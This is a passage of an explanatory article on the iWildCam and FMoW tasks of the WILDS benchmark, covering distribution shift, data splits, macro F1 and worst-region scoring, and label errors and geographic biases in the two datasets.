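# The iWildCam and FMoW tasks of the WILDS benchmark: what camera-trap and satellite tests measure about distribution shift

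## Distribution shift and the WILDS benchmark

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for measuring how well machine-learning models perform under distribution shift, a difference between the data they were trained on and the data they are used on. Such a shift arises whenever someone trains a model on data from one place or period and uses it in another, as when a hospital installs a diagnostic system trained on other hospitals' patients. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced the collection in *WILDS* (2020). In one of its tasks, iWildCam, a model has to name the animal in a photo from an automatic wildlife camera that supplied none of its training data. In another, FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model has to name the type of building or land use in satellite images taken years after its training images, and to do so in every region of the world.

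### Training, testing and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ocelot" or "airport". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on images that people have already labelled, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The standard method, which minimises the average error over the training set, is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

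Labelled images are often scarce, so practitioners rarely start from random weights. They take a network already trained on a large general collection, often the ImageNet photographs of everyday objects, and continue training it on their own smaller dataset. The first stage is called pretraining and the second is called fine-tuning.

Developers test a trained model by scoring it on labelled images held back from training. They usually shuffle all the images and split them at random, so the training and test sets come from the same source. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A good score on an i.i.d. test is evidence that the model will do well on more data of the same kind, but weak evidence that it will do well on other kinds.

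Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of why in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. A randomly held-out test set has the same layout, so a model can pass it with any of the three. This network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere.

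Geirhos and colleagues call a rule of this kind a shortcut, and they also give examples from real systems. A classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows does well on cows in pastures but fails on a cow on a beach. One pneumonia detector had learned to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. It worked at the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly at new ones. A model could learn a similar shortcut from a fixed wildlife camera, since all the camera's photos have the same background.

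### Domains and mixtures

To describe exactly what changes between training and test, Koh and colleagues divide the data into domains. A domain is a labelled source of data: one camera in iWildCam, one combination of period and region in FMoW. Each example has three parts, the image *x*, the correct label *y* and the domain *d*. Each domain has its own fixed distribution *P*<sub>d</sub>, which gives the probability of getting any particular image and label from that source. The training and test distributions are then two mixtures of the same pool of *D* domains:

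$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weight *q*<sub>d</sub> is the share of the data that comes from domain *d*, so the weights in each mixture add up to one. An example is drawn from a mixture by picking a domain at random according to the weights, then taking an image from that domain. In this simplified model, the distribution shifts only when the weights change. In practice, a domain can change too, for instance when the forest in front of a camera burns down. FMoW avoids this problem by making the time period part of the domain, so that Africa before 2013 and Africa after 2016 count as different domains.

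In domain generalisation, no test domain appears in training. In iWildCam, for example, the training cameras have positive weight in the training mixture and zero weight in the test mixture, and the test cameras have the reverse. The aim is usually a low average error over the new domains.

In subpopulation shift, the test domains all appear in training but in different proportions, and models are judged on the group where they do worst. FMoW has this structure across regions. Its training set contains far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, so a model could fail on Africa and still look good on average. The benchmark therefore scores each region separately and reports the lowest score. FMoW also tests domain generalisation across time, because its training set contains no images from the test years.

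Label shift is a change in how common each class is, and it follows from the mixture formula whenever the domains have different class frequencies. Suppose a dataset has two cameras, and deer make up 80% of the photos from the first and 20% of the photos from the second. If the first camera supplies 90% of the training data, 74% of the training photos show deer. If the cameras' shares are swapped in the test data, the figure drops to 26%, although nothing has changed at either camera.

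In-distribution (ID) data come from the same sources as the training data, such as the same cameras or years. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from different sources, such as new cameras or later years.

A training method for WILDS can use the domain of every training example to compare cameras or regions and look for features that hold across all of them. At test time the model receives the image, sometimes with its domain, but in pure domain generalisation the name of an unfamiliar camera doesn't help by itself. Domain adaptation, a related problem, is easier in one respect because the developer also has unlabelled data from the test sources and can adjust the model to them.

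### Artificial and natural shifts

Many earlier benchmarks created their distribution shifts artificially. ImageNet-C adds noise and other corruptions to photographs. Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits. With PACS, researchers train a model on cartoons and other stylised pictures, then test it on photographs. The advantage of such tests is that the experimenter knows what has changed. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that synthetic datasets allow complete control, while real ones are realistic but may contain unintended shifts. For example, someone who samples photos of older women and younger men to study how a classifier confuses age with gender cannot ensure that skin tone stays balanced as well.

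Robustness to an artificial shift need not carry over to a natural one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. It counted a shift as natural if the test images were unmodified, and as synthetic if someone had altered existing images to test robustness. Because more accurate models tend to do better on every test, the paper measured effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy under a shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Among models not trained in the standard way, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected replica of the ImageNet test set. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes calculated to fool a model, the correlation was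 −0.05.

*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studied a case closer to FMoW: predicting land cover and cropland from satellite images with the help of easily obtained extra information, such as climate data. Using this information as an additional input tended to raise accuracy on familiar data but could lower it on new data. The paper traces the harm to hidden conditions that affect the extra measurement and vary from place to place. A model learns how heavily to rely on the measurement, but always with a slight error. This error matters little while the measurement stays within its usual range, but it leads to large errors in the predictions for a region where the measurement varies much more widely. In a post presenting WILDS, the Stanford AI Lab cited this work to support the point that a method can improve robustness on a standard vision dataset and consistently harm it on satellite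 imagery.

Artificial tests are still useful and sometimes predict real behaviour. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a correlation between performance on synthetic and real-world corruptions in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. Taori and colleagues' result concerns averages over many corruptions. Some individual corruptions tracked natural shifts better than others, though none did so consistently. Researchers therefore need test sets with natural shifts to check, case by case, whether robustness transfers.

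### How WILDS came about

WILDS was an attempt to supply such test sets. Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa of Stanford were the joint first authors. Their team of 23 included members from universities including Berkeley, Cornell, Caltech and Tokyo, the French agricultural institute INRAE, Microsoft Research and the biotechnology company Recursion. Several were specialists in the fields the data came from, such as Sara Beery, who had already built camera-trap datasets. The team objected that widely used datasets were mostly designed for i.i.d. data, while people applying machine learning in hospitals or nature reserves ran into distribution shifts all the time.

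*WILDS v1.0 Release* (Sagawa, 2020) announced the first version, with seven datasets, on 14 December 2020. The collection had grown to ten by July 2021, when the team presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In December 2021, *WILDS v2.0 Release* (Koh, 2021) announced the addition of 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. According to the WILDS project site, this update did not change the labelled data or the scoring rules, so earlier results remain directly comparable with later ones.

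Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset only if it met three criteria.

1. **Performance drops.** The shift had to make standard models substantially worse. The ten datasets are therefore a selection of harmful shifts, and no guide to how often shifts do harm.
2. **Real-world relevance.** The split between training and test data, and the way of scoring, had to reflect a situation that practitioners actually face. The team chose both together with experts in each field.
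3. **Potential leverage.** The training data had to contain something that a better method could exploit, since no model can be expected to handle arbitrary changes. For this reason the training sets span several domains and come with domain labels.

Relevance is the hardest of these to judge, and Koh and colleagues assess it separately for the data, the task with its metric, and the split. A dataset can be relevant in one of these respects but not another. If a pedestrian detector is trained only on daytime photos and tested only at night, the photos are real but the split is unrealistic, because any sensible developer would train on both kinds. The camera-trap task is open to question because conservationists often want to know how many individual animals of each species live in an area. Naming the species in each photo does not directly give them that number, but it is still useful to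 them.

### Why wildlife cameras and satellites

Ecologists monitor animal populations with camera traps, which are cameras triggered by heat or motion. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes how these studies collect and sort their photos. The cameras are cheap, so a single study may deploy hundreds. A biologist visits each one about once a month to change the batteries and collect the memory card. Wind and warm air rising from the ground also trigger the cameras, so many photos contain no animal. Experts sort all the photos by hand, and the time this takes limits how much data a project can use.

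The obvious solution is to label photos from a few pilot locations, train a classifier on them and use it to sort the rest. This works only if the classifier is accurate on photos from cameras with no labelled data. Labelling a sample from every camera would defeat much of the purpose, and new cameras go up all the time. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) note in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that models had proved hard to transfer from one region to another, where both the backgrounds and the species may be new. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a model for this kind of transfer, with test data from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

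Satellite images are also plentiful, but labels for them are scarce. Governments and aid organisations can use the images to track deforestation, map where people live or predict harvests. *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) presents over a million images from more than 200 countries, assembled to encourage models that recognise what buildings and land are used for. People have to label such images by checking on the ground or studying the images themselves, and *There is no data like more data* (2021), a review of remote-sensing datasets, describes manual labelling at scale as expensive, slow and error-prone. Xie and colleagues point out that labels are scarce in some African countries because there is no money for the surveys that would produce them. A model for those countries has to extrapolate from other countries, and also from the past, since towns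 grow and land use changes after the labelling is done. If the model is accurate only where data are abundant, it will be least useful in the places where other information is hardest to get.

Researchers with no particular interest in animals or land use also use both tasks. Camera traps come unusually close to a controlled experiment with natural images. The camera never moves and no photographer chooses the moment or the framing, so photos of the same species from two cameras differ mainly in surroundings and equipment. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019) gave this reason for using camera traps to study generalisation. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020), the source of the WILDS task, extended the idea to a larger geographic scale with photos from the Wildlife Conservation Society. FMoW adds change over many years and a direct comparison between regions of the world,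 which a set of fixed cameras lacks.

Developers of general-purpose methods therefore often report results on both tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses them to test a way of fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) uses them to test a new method for domain generalisation.

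## The camera-trap task: images, splits and score

iWildCam-WILDS, the WILDS version of the camera-trap task, contains 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps in several countries. The photos and their labels come from the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS). A model has to assign each photo to one of 182 classes. One of these is "empty", for photos with no animal in them, so the common description of the task as having 182 species is slightly wrong.

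### What the photos show

*The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* lists six common difficulties with camera-trap photos: poor light, motion blur, animals that are small in the picture, animals hidden behind bushes or rocks, camouflage, and animals too close to the lens to fit in the picture. The default WILDS model also uses photos reduced to 448 × 448 pixels.

The class distribution is long-tailed, with a few large classes and many small ones. According to Koh and colleagues, empty photos make up 34% of the dataset. The next largest classes are the ocellated turkey (8%), the great curassow (6%), the impala and the black-fronted duiker (4% each), the white-lipped peccary, the Central American agouti and the ocelot (3% each), and the gray fox and the cow (2% each). These ten classes cover about 69% of the photos, and the other 172 classes cover the rest.

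The number of photos per camera is just as uneven, ranging from 1 to 8,494. The median is 194, but a few very active cameras raise the mean to about 629. Each camera also records only a few kinds of animal. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) reports between 1 and 24 classes per camera, with fewer than five at half of the cameras. Moving a few cameras from one split to another can therefore change which species appear in each split and how often.

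### From competition to benchmark

The data come from iWildCam, a series of public competitions on the website Kaggle. In the first, in 2018, entrants only had to detect whether a photo contained an animal. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* describes 292,732 photos from 143 locations in the American Southwest, 68 of them reserved for testing. The organisers stayed within one region so that the animals and plants would be similar across locations. Their baseline model reached 74.1% accuracy, and the winner among ten teams reached 93.4%.

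The 2019 competition was much harder. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019) kept the photos from the Southwest for training but used 153,730 photos from Idaho for testing, and competitors had to identify the species. Five of the eight test classes (moose, wolf, black bear, pronghorn and elk) did not appear in the Southwest photos. For these, competitors could train models on computer-generated scenes or on images from iNaturalist, a website where the public posts and identifies wildlife photos. The baseline's accuracy was only 27.6%.

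In 2020 the organisers switched to WCS photos from 12 countries, with 441 locations for training and 111 others for testing. They also supplied satellite images of each camera's surroundings. In 2021, Beery, Agarwal and colleagues removed photos that were corrupted, mislabelled or in ambiguous categories, leaving 203,314 training photos from 323 locations (*The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset*). They also changed the task from naming species to counting individual animals. *Counting Animals in Camera-Traps Image Sequences without Count Labels* (2026), which presents the winning method, explains that the organisers collected counts only for the test set, to encourage methods that learn to count without count labels.

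WILDS kept the 2020 task of naming species. The organisers were keeping the competition's test labels secret for a later competition, so Koh and colleagues divided its training photos into new training and test sets. They also adopted the 2021 clean-up, which dropped the class "unknown" and removed photos taken indoors or with people in the background. As a result, WILDS has the same number of locations as the 2021 training set and only 285 fewer photos.

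Some early papers give other figures. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), for example, describes 186 classes and 324 cameras. The WILDS team changed several datasets in version 1.1 and warned that the changes would disrupt ongoing experiments. Scores from version 1.0 should not be compared directly with later ones.

### The five splits

iWildCam-WILDS has five parts, or splits. Developers fit the model on the training set and use a validation set for decisions such as when to stop training, so that the test set plays no part in building the model. WILDS provides an OOD and an ID version of both the validation set and the test set.

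| Split | Name in the software | Photos | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | train | 129,809 | 243 camera traps |
| OOD validation | val | 14,961 | 32 other camera traps |
| OOD test | test | 42,791 | 48 other camera traps |
| ID validation | id_val | 7,314 | training traps, on other days |
| ID test | id_test | 8,154 | training traps, on other days |

In the WILDS software, the splits named simply "val" and "test" contain images from the new cameras. The labelled data are an 11 GB download, and a standard training run takes about seven hours on one NVIDIA V100 GPU.

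Koh and colleagues built the splits in three steps.

1. They divided the camera traps at random into an OOD test group, an OOD validation group and a group of all the others.
2. They took the photos from this last group and divided them at random by date into the training, ID validation and ID test sets. All the photos from one burst, the rapid series that a camera takes after a single trigger, went into the same set. Some cameras had too few dates to appear in all three sets, and their photos all went into training.
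3. They removed test photos of any class that did not occur in the training set.

The first step assigned cameras to splits at random, which limits what the OOD test measures. The test cameras come from the same WCS projects as the training cameras, and many probably stand in the same countries and habitats. The benchmark therefore tests a move to a new camera, a smaller shift than the 2019 competition's move from the Southwest to Idaho. Strictly, each "camera" is a location, because the WILDS software treats the location as the domain. WCS biologists sometimes placed several cameras at one location, each with its own background and hardware.

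The second step makes the ID sets slightly unrepresentative of the training cameras because it leaves out cameras that took photos on too few different dates. Dividing by date corrected a flaw in version 1.0, which assigned photos one by one and so allowed near-identical shots into both the training and ID test sets.

The OOD validation and test sets have only 32 and 48 cameras, so they also differ from each other. Irie and colleagues compared two saved versions of models from the same training runs, one chosen for its accuracy on the OOD validation set and the other for its macro F1 there. The version chosen for accuracy was more accurate on the validation cameras, at 66.6% against 64.1%, but the two were almost level on the test cameras, at 68.6% and 69.0%. A developer who improves a model on the validation cameras therefore cannot count on the same improvement on the test cameras.

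### No unknown species

Because of the third step, the task never tests a model on a species it had no chance to learn, which makes it a closed-set problem. The 2020 and 2021 competitions had the same restriction, but the 2019 competition deliberately included species missing from its camera-trap training photos.

A working camera, however, may photograph a species that no training camera recorded, because the animal has just moved into the area or is very rare. A standard classifier must choose one of its 182 labels, so its answer will be wrong. iWildCam-WILDS does not count these errors, so its scores somewhat overstate how well a classifier would do at new sites. The missing species tend to be rare, since a common animal would probably have passed at least one of the 243 training cameras.

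### Precision, recall and macro F1

The main WILDS score for this task is macro F1, which gives every class the same weight. WILDS also reports accuracy, the share of photos that a model labels correctly. A model can have high accuracy by doing well on empty photos and a few common animals while failing on nearly everything else.

Macro F1 combines two measures for each class, precision and recall. For leopards, precision is the share of photos labelled "leopard" that really show a leopard, and recall is the share of real leopard photos that the model labels "leopard". A model can raise either one at the expense of the other. Labelling every photo "leopard" gives perfect recall but very low precision, while using the label only for the clearest photo probably does the reverse.

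Let *TP* (true positives) be the number of leopard photos that the model labels correctly, *FP* (false positives) the number of other photos that it labels "leopard", and *FN* (false negatives) the number of leopard photos that it labels as something else. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value:

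$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all *C* classes that occur in the test set:

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F_{1,c}$$

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photos: 600 empty, 380 of deer and 20 of leopards. A model labels 590 of the empty photos correctly and the other 10 as deer. It labels 370 of the deer photos correctly and the other 10 as empty. It labels all 20 leopard photos as deer.

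| Class | Photos | Times the model used the label | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 600 | 600 | 590 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Deer | 380 | 400 | 370 | 92.5% | 97.4% | 94.9% |
| Leopard | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% (by convention) | 0% | 0% |

The model is right on 960 of the 1,000 photos, so its accuracy is 96%. Its macro F1 is the average of 98.3%, 94.9% and 0%, which is 64.4%.

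Suppose a second model treats the empty photos the same way but finds 15 of the 20 leopards and labels the other five as deer. It also mistakes 25 deer for leopards. Its accuracy is slightly lower, at 95%. For leopards, its precision is only 37.5%, but its recall is 75% and its F1 is 50%. The F1 for deer falls a little, to 93.2%, and macro F1 rises to 80.5%. Someone choosing by accuracy would take the first model, even though the second is better for finding leopards.

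Accuracy and macro F1 have conflicted in practice. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* tested a training method called Fish on the early version of the dataset. Fish was about one percentage point more accurate than standard training at new cameras, but its macro F1 was about one point lower, which the paper took as a sign that Fish was worse at classifying rarer species. Irie and colleagues found that accuracy and macro F1 peaked at different times within a single training run. They recommend choosing a separate version of the model for each score and stating which score guided the choice.

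### Why rare species get so much weight

Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because endangered species are rare and often the most important to monitor accurately. Ecologists use camera traps to find these species and identify the habitats they need. They also use the species labels in models of species richness, the number of species living in an area. A classifier that never identifies rare species would make an area seem to have fewer species than it does, even if it were accurate on common ones.

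Rarity in the dataset is only a rough guide to rarity in nature. A species can have few photos because few cameras were in its range, or because it rarely triggers the sensor. Macro F1 gives such a species the same weight as an endangered one with equally few photos.

Macro F1 also gives little weight to recognising empty photos, because "empty" is only one class among many. Yet filtering out these photos could save a great deal of work. The biologists behind the 2018 competition estimated that they could label about three photos a minute and spent nearly 500 hours per project labelling. At some locations, up to 70% of the photos had no animal in them. A team that mainly wants to discard empty photos learns more from a model's precision and recall on the "empty" class.

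### Why the score is unstable

Macro F1 weights every class equally, so it is sensitive to luck on species with few photos. Suppose a species has only two test photos and the model never gives its label to a photo of anything else. The F1 for this species is 100% if the model recognises both photos and 67% if it misses one. In a test set with 100 classes, that one miss lowers macro F1 by a third of a percentage point but has a negligible effect on accuracy across 42,791 photos.

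*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how ID and OOD scores are related, reports that many iWildCam-WILDS classes have ten or fewer test photos. To estimate the resulting uncertainty in macro F1, it first calculates each class's standard 95% margin of error for a proportion near one half, given the number of test photos. It then averages these margins over the classes and divides by the square root of the number of classes, because independent errors partly cancel out. By this method, the F1 of a class with ten photos is uncertain by about 31 percentage points in either direction. For a test set of 100 such classes, macro F1 would be uncertain by about 3 points.

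*Accuracy on the Line* calls its intervals for single classes somewhat pessimistic. But the calculation treats each photo as independent, and ten photos of a rare species may all come from one burst showing one animal. A model will then tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong, which increases the real uncertainty. Small differences in macro F1 between two methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

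Macro F1 scores for different splits may be averages over different sets of species, because the metric includes only classes present in the split, and a rare species may occur at a validation camera but at none of the test cameras. Accuracy is also hard to compare between splits because it depends on the share of empty photos, which happens to be smaller in the OOD validation split than in the others.

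### Errors in the labels

Some of the labels are wrong, mostly because some ecologists give a whole burst one label, while others check every frame. If an ocelot walks past a camera and leaves the picture before the last frame, a label for the whole burst marks that frame "ocelot" too, although it shows only vegetation. A model that correctly answers "empty" is then scored as wrong.

*TorchQL* (2023), which presents a programming tool for finding errors in data and models, found several such cases in iWildCam, including a burst of this kind with an ocelot. Its method measures how much the pixels change between consecutive frames. It uses frames labelled "empty" to estimate how much change to expect without an animal, then looks for frames that show similarly little change but are labelled with an animal.

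When biologists cannot identify an animal in one frame, they often look at a clearer frame from the same burst and flip back and forth to follow the animal's movement. The label for a dark or blurred photo may therefore be correct but impossible for a model to infer from that photo alone.

These problems limit every model's score by an unknown amount. The organisers of the 2018 competition estimated that up to 5% of their labels were wrong, but those were different photos from different biologists. Koh and colleagues state that the errors are equally present in the ID and OOD data. If so, the errors alone would not create a gap between the ID and OOD scores. Equal error rates are plausible because cameras were assigned at random, but they are not guaranteed, because labelling habits vary between ecologists and the OOD test set has only 48 cameras.

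*Accuracy on the Line* tried to reduce the problem by excluding doubtful photos from the scoring. It kept only photos labelled "empty" and those in which MegaDetector, a program that finds animals in camera-trap photos, detected an animal with at least 95% confidence. This made the relationship between ID and OOD scores only slightly tighter. The filter probably also removed some correctly labelled photos in which the animal was hard to see, so scores with and without it are not directly comparable.

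Newer collections have the same problem on a larger scale. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), a paper on a model trained on images from across the tree of life, mentions camera-trap records with up to 10,000 photos under one label. A record labelled "duck", for example, may go on to show a swan and then a goose. The team kept only records with 15 photos or fewer.

### One photo at a time

WILDS scores every photo separately, even though each one comes with a camera number, a burst number and the time it was taken. A burst of ten frames counts ten times, so an animal affects the score more if it stays in front of the camera longer. The standard models also classify each photo separately, whereas the leading teams in the 2020 competition combined information from whole bursts and used MegaDetector to crop each photo to the animal before classifying it.

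Koh and colleagues deliberately left MegaDetector out of their standard models. Its training photos are not public, so researchers cannot retrain it or find out which of its data helped. Training such a detector also requires people to draw a box around every animal, which takes far more work than naming the species, and many more photos have only a species name. The team wanted to encourage methods that can learn from these simpler labels. Entries on the public leaderboard may use MegaDetector or other animal detectors, but they are marked as different from entries that use only the training data provided.

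## The satellite task: images, splits and score

FMoW-WILDS, the WILDS version of Functional Map of the World, contains 141,696 labelled satellite images from 2002 to 2017. A model has to assign each image to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as "airport", "crop field" or "place of worship". It learns from images taken before 2013. The main test uses images from 2016 and 2017, and WILDS scores the model separately for Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania.

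### The original dataset

Christie and colleagues worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and at DigitalGlobe, the company whose satellites took the images. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, supported the work. A public prize challenge on the data ran from September to December 2017. The full dataset's 1,047,691 images cover 207 of the world's 247 country codes, some of which stand for territories.

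Each image comes with at least one box drawn around a building or piece of land, and the task is to name what is in the box. With satellite datasets, a model often has to find the objects as well, but that requires someone to label every object in every image. This would take far too long in a dense housing district, so the team labelled a few clear examples per image and gave the boxes to the model as input. Some boxes contain none of the 62 categories and have a 63rd label, "false detection".

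Most sites appear in several images taken at different times. On average, the first and last images of a site are about 3.8 years apart. About 21% of sites have only one image, 95% have ten or fewer, and the maximum is 41. The team collected repeated views because a single overhead image may not show what a place is used for. A car park that fills up during business hours suggests an office building rather than a block of flats. In one of the paper's examples, a box shows a road among vegetation in one image and only water in another, which together indicate a flooded road.

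### How the team chose and labelled the sites

The team drew its categories from sources such as a NATO dictionary of geographic features and the feature list of OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. It grouped them by purpose. For example, tennis courts and soccer fields are both "recreational facility", because the team hoped a model would also recognise a rugby field that way. The labelling had three stages.

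1. **Sites.** The team took candidate sites from several volunteer-made map datasets. It removed sites that were too close together, typically within 500 metres, and capped the numbers for categories that were heavily concentrated in certain places. Online workers then looked at satellite images to confirm that each site contained what the map claimed.
2. **Images.** The team searched DigitalGlobe's archive for images of the confirmed sites and discarded about 30% of them as too cloudy.
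3. **Boxes.** A smaller group of trusted workers drew the boxes, and a second trusted group graded them.

In all, 642 people spent about 2,800 hours on the labels. But *Hydra* (2018), which presents a classifier for these images, lists inaccurate annotations among the recurring problems, along with large differences in the size of the boxed areas.

The procedure also introduced geographic biases. The maps listed 1,938 possible wind farms in the United States, but the workers rejected many of them, probably because a thin tower is hard to see from above. Most of the barns are in Europe, where OpenStreetMap's volunteers use the "barn" tag most often.

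Christie and colleagues tested how well such patterns predict an image's category by training a model only on accompanying information, such as the date, the map zone and the angle of the sun. It did badly on most categories, but on flooded roads it reached an F1 of 62.5%, compared with 29.6% for a model given only the images. Flooded roads presumably cluster in a few places and dates, because the team took some of its examples from disaster-relief campaigns. The standard WILDS models receive only the image, but they could still learn a similar shortcut if the image shows roughly where it was taken.

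### Which places and land uses are missing

Coverage is wide but very uneven. The United States has 18,750 sites and France 7,470, while Nigeria has 383 and Ethiopia 58, fewer than Luxembourg's 133. The published counts for all African countries and territories add up to about 8,300 sites, or 7% of the total. More than half of these are in Algeria, Egypt, South Africa and Libya.

The categories are uneven too. *GeoAI in resource-constrained environments* (2024) criticises them for emphasising industrial features and leaving out small-scale farming. Functional Map of the World does have a "crop field" category, but no separate ones for land uses such as rice paddies or agroforestry. It divides built-up land much more finely, with separate categories for airports, airport hangars, airport terminals and runways. High accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model could map a mainly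 rural country.

### What WILDS changed

Koh and colleagues kept only the ordinary colour (RGB) images from the original dataset. They dropped the multispectral image paired with each one, which has four or eight colour bands, including near-infrared. They also shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels, although the originals can be thousands of pixels wide. This makes the data much easier to download and train on, but it loses fine detail.

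The third change was to treat every image as a separate example, so a model no longer has a site's other views. Christie and colleagues' results suggest how much this lowers the score. Their image-only model's F1 averaged 61.8% over the 62 categories when it classified each view alone and 67.8% when it combined all the views of a site. WILDS supplies the time and coordinates of every image, so a method could still group the views or use the location, though the standard models do neither.

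Scoring each image separately also makes some labels doubtful. Christie and colleagues warn that some images of a place labelled, for example, "construction site" may not show one. A model that correctly recognises the finished building could receive no credit.

### The five splits

| Split | Years | Images | Part of the original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2002–2012 | 76,863 | training |
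| OOD validation | 2013–2015 | 19,915 | validation |
| OOD test | 2016–2017 | 22,108 | test |
| ID validation | 2002–2012 | 11,483 | validation |
| ID test | 2002–2012 | 11,327 | test |

Koh and colleagues write these periods as 2002–2013, 2013–2016 and 2016–2018, but the final year of each is not included. The data span 16 years, and each combination of a year and a region is one domain. This gives 80 domains, with 55 for training, 15 for OOD validation and 10 for the OOD test.

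Before WILDS, Christie and colleagues had put all the images of a site into the same part of their dataset and balanced the parts by category, map zone, image resolution, viewing angle and number of views. WILDS added the splits by year and kept this division, so no site in the training set appears in any validation or test set.

The in-distribution (ID) test is therefore a more demanding reference in FMoW-WILDS than in iWildCam. Its images come from the same years and regions as the training images but show different sites, so a model has to handle new places. The ID test photos in iWildCam come from the training cameras, so their backgrounds already appear in the training data.

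The ID and OOD test sets can share sites because both come from the original test data. The same hospital might appear in the ID test set in a 2010 image and in the OOD test set in a 2017 image. This overlap reduces the chance that the two sets differ only because one happened to receive harder sites.

### What the figure of 523,846 counts

The five splits add up to 141,696 images, but many descriptions of FMoW-WILDS, including Koh and colleagues' own overview of the ten datasets, give its size as 523,846. According to their appendix, the larger figure is the number of RGB images in the original dataset, which is half of the 1,047,691 total because the images come in pairs.

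*Hydra* lists 363,572 training images, 53,041 validation images and 53,473 test images in the public parts of the original dataset. Subtracting the WILDS splits from these counts shows where the other images went.

| RGB images in the original dataset | Number |
|---|---|
| The five labelled WILDS splits | 141,696 |
| Training sites, photographed in 2013 or later | 286,709 |
| Sites that the organisers kept secret for judging the prize challenge | 53,760 |
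| Validation and test sites, in years that WILDS leaves out for them | 41,681 |
| Total | 523,846 |

WILDS left out the later images of training sites so that models could not train on images from the test period. The last row covers validation images from 2016 onwards and test images from 2013 to 2015.

The second and third rows add up to 340,469, which is also the number of unlabelled FMoW images in the second release of WILDS, presented by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They reused the leftover images without their labels so that researchers could test methods that learn from unlabelled data. None of these images show a site from the labelled OOD validation or test sets.

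The distinction matters when comparing results, because some studies draw on the larger pool. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) uses 152,196 images from only 25 countries, which is more images than the five official splits contain together, so its results and the official scores come from different data.

### New years, familiar regions

FMoW-WILDS combines domain generalisation across time with a shift across regions, which is a subpopulation shift because all five regions appear in every split. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) accordingly treats the official test set as a subpopulation shift across continents.

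WILDS held out no countries in the satellite task, but other papers describe a test on countries absent from training. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning CLIP, describes images from 62 countries taken between 2014 and 2017, with more than 340,000 training images from 45 countries and an OOD test on 17 "held-out countries". In fact, 62 is the number of categories, and the 76,863 training images all date from before 2013. The paper reports two ID scores and one OOD score for each model, which would fit the official splits, so perhaps only the description is wrong. But a reader who trusted the description would take the scores as evidence that a model works in countries where it has no training data.

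A few very small countries may be missing from the training set by chance. Six countries, including Monaco and Vanuatu, each have only one site in the original dataset. If that site is in the original validation or test data, the training set has no images from that country. These cases are too few to affect the scores.

An official FMoW-WILDS score doesn't measure transfer between countries, because every region and nearly every country was available for training. Researchers who want to test such transfer have to make their own splits. Ignoring the dates, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on one country and tested it on another. They compared its accuracy with that of a model trained on the target country. The loss of accuracy tended to be larger between countries that were less alike, according to a measure calculated from the locations alone (the absolute rank correlation was about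 0.65).

### Worst-region accuracy

WILDS reports two scores for this task: average accuracy over all test images, and worst-region accuracy, the accuracy in whichever of the five regions the model does worst. If a test set has *n*<sub>r</sub> images from region *r*, and the model labels *k*<sub>r</sub> of them correctly, then

$$\text{average} = \frac{\sum_r k_r}{\sum_r n_r} \qquad\qquad \text{worst-region} = \min_r \frac{k_r}{n_r}$$

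The average weights each region by its share of the images, so a region with few images has little effect on it. The following numbers are invented.

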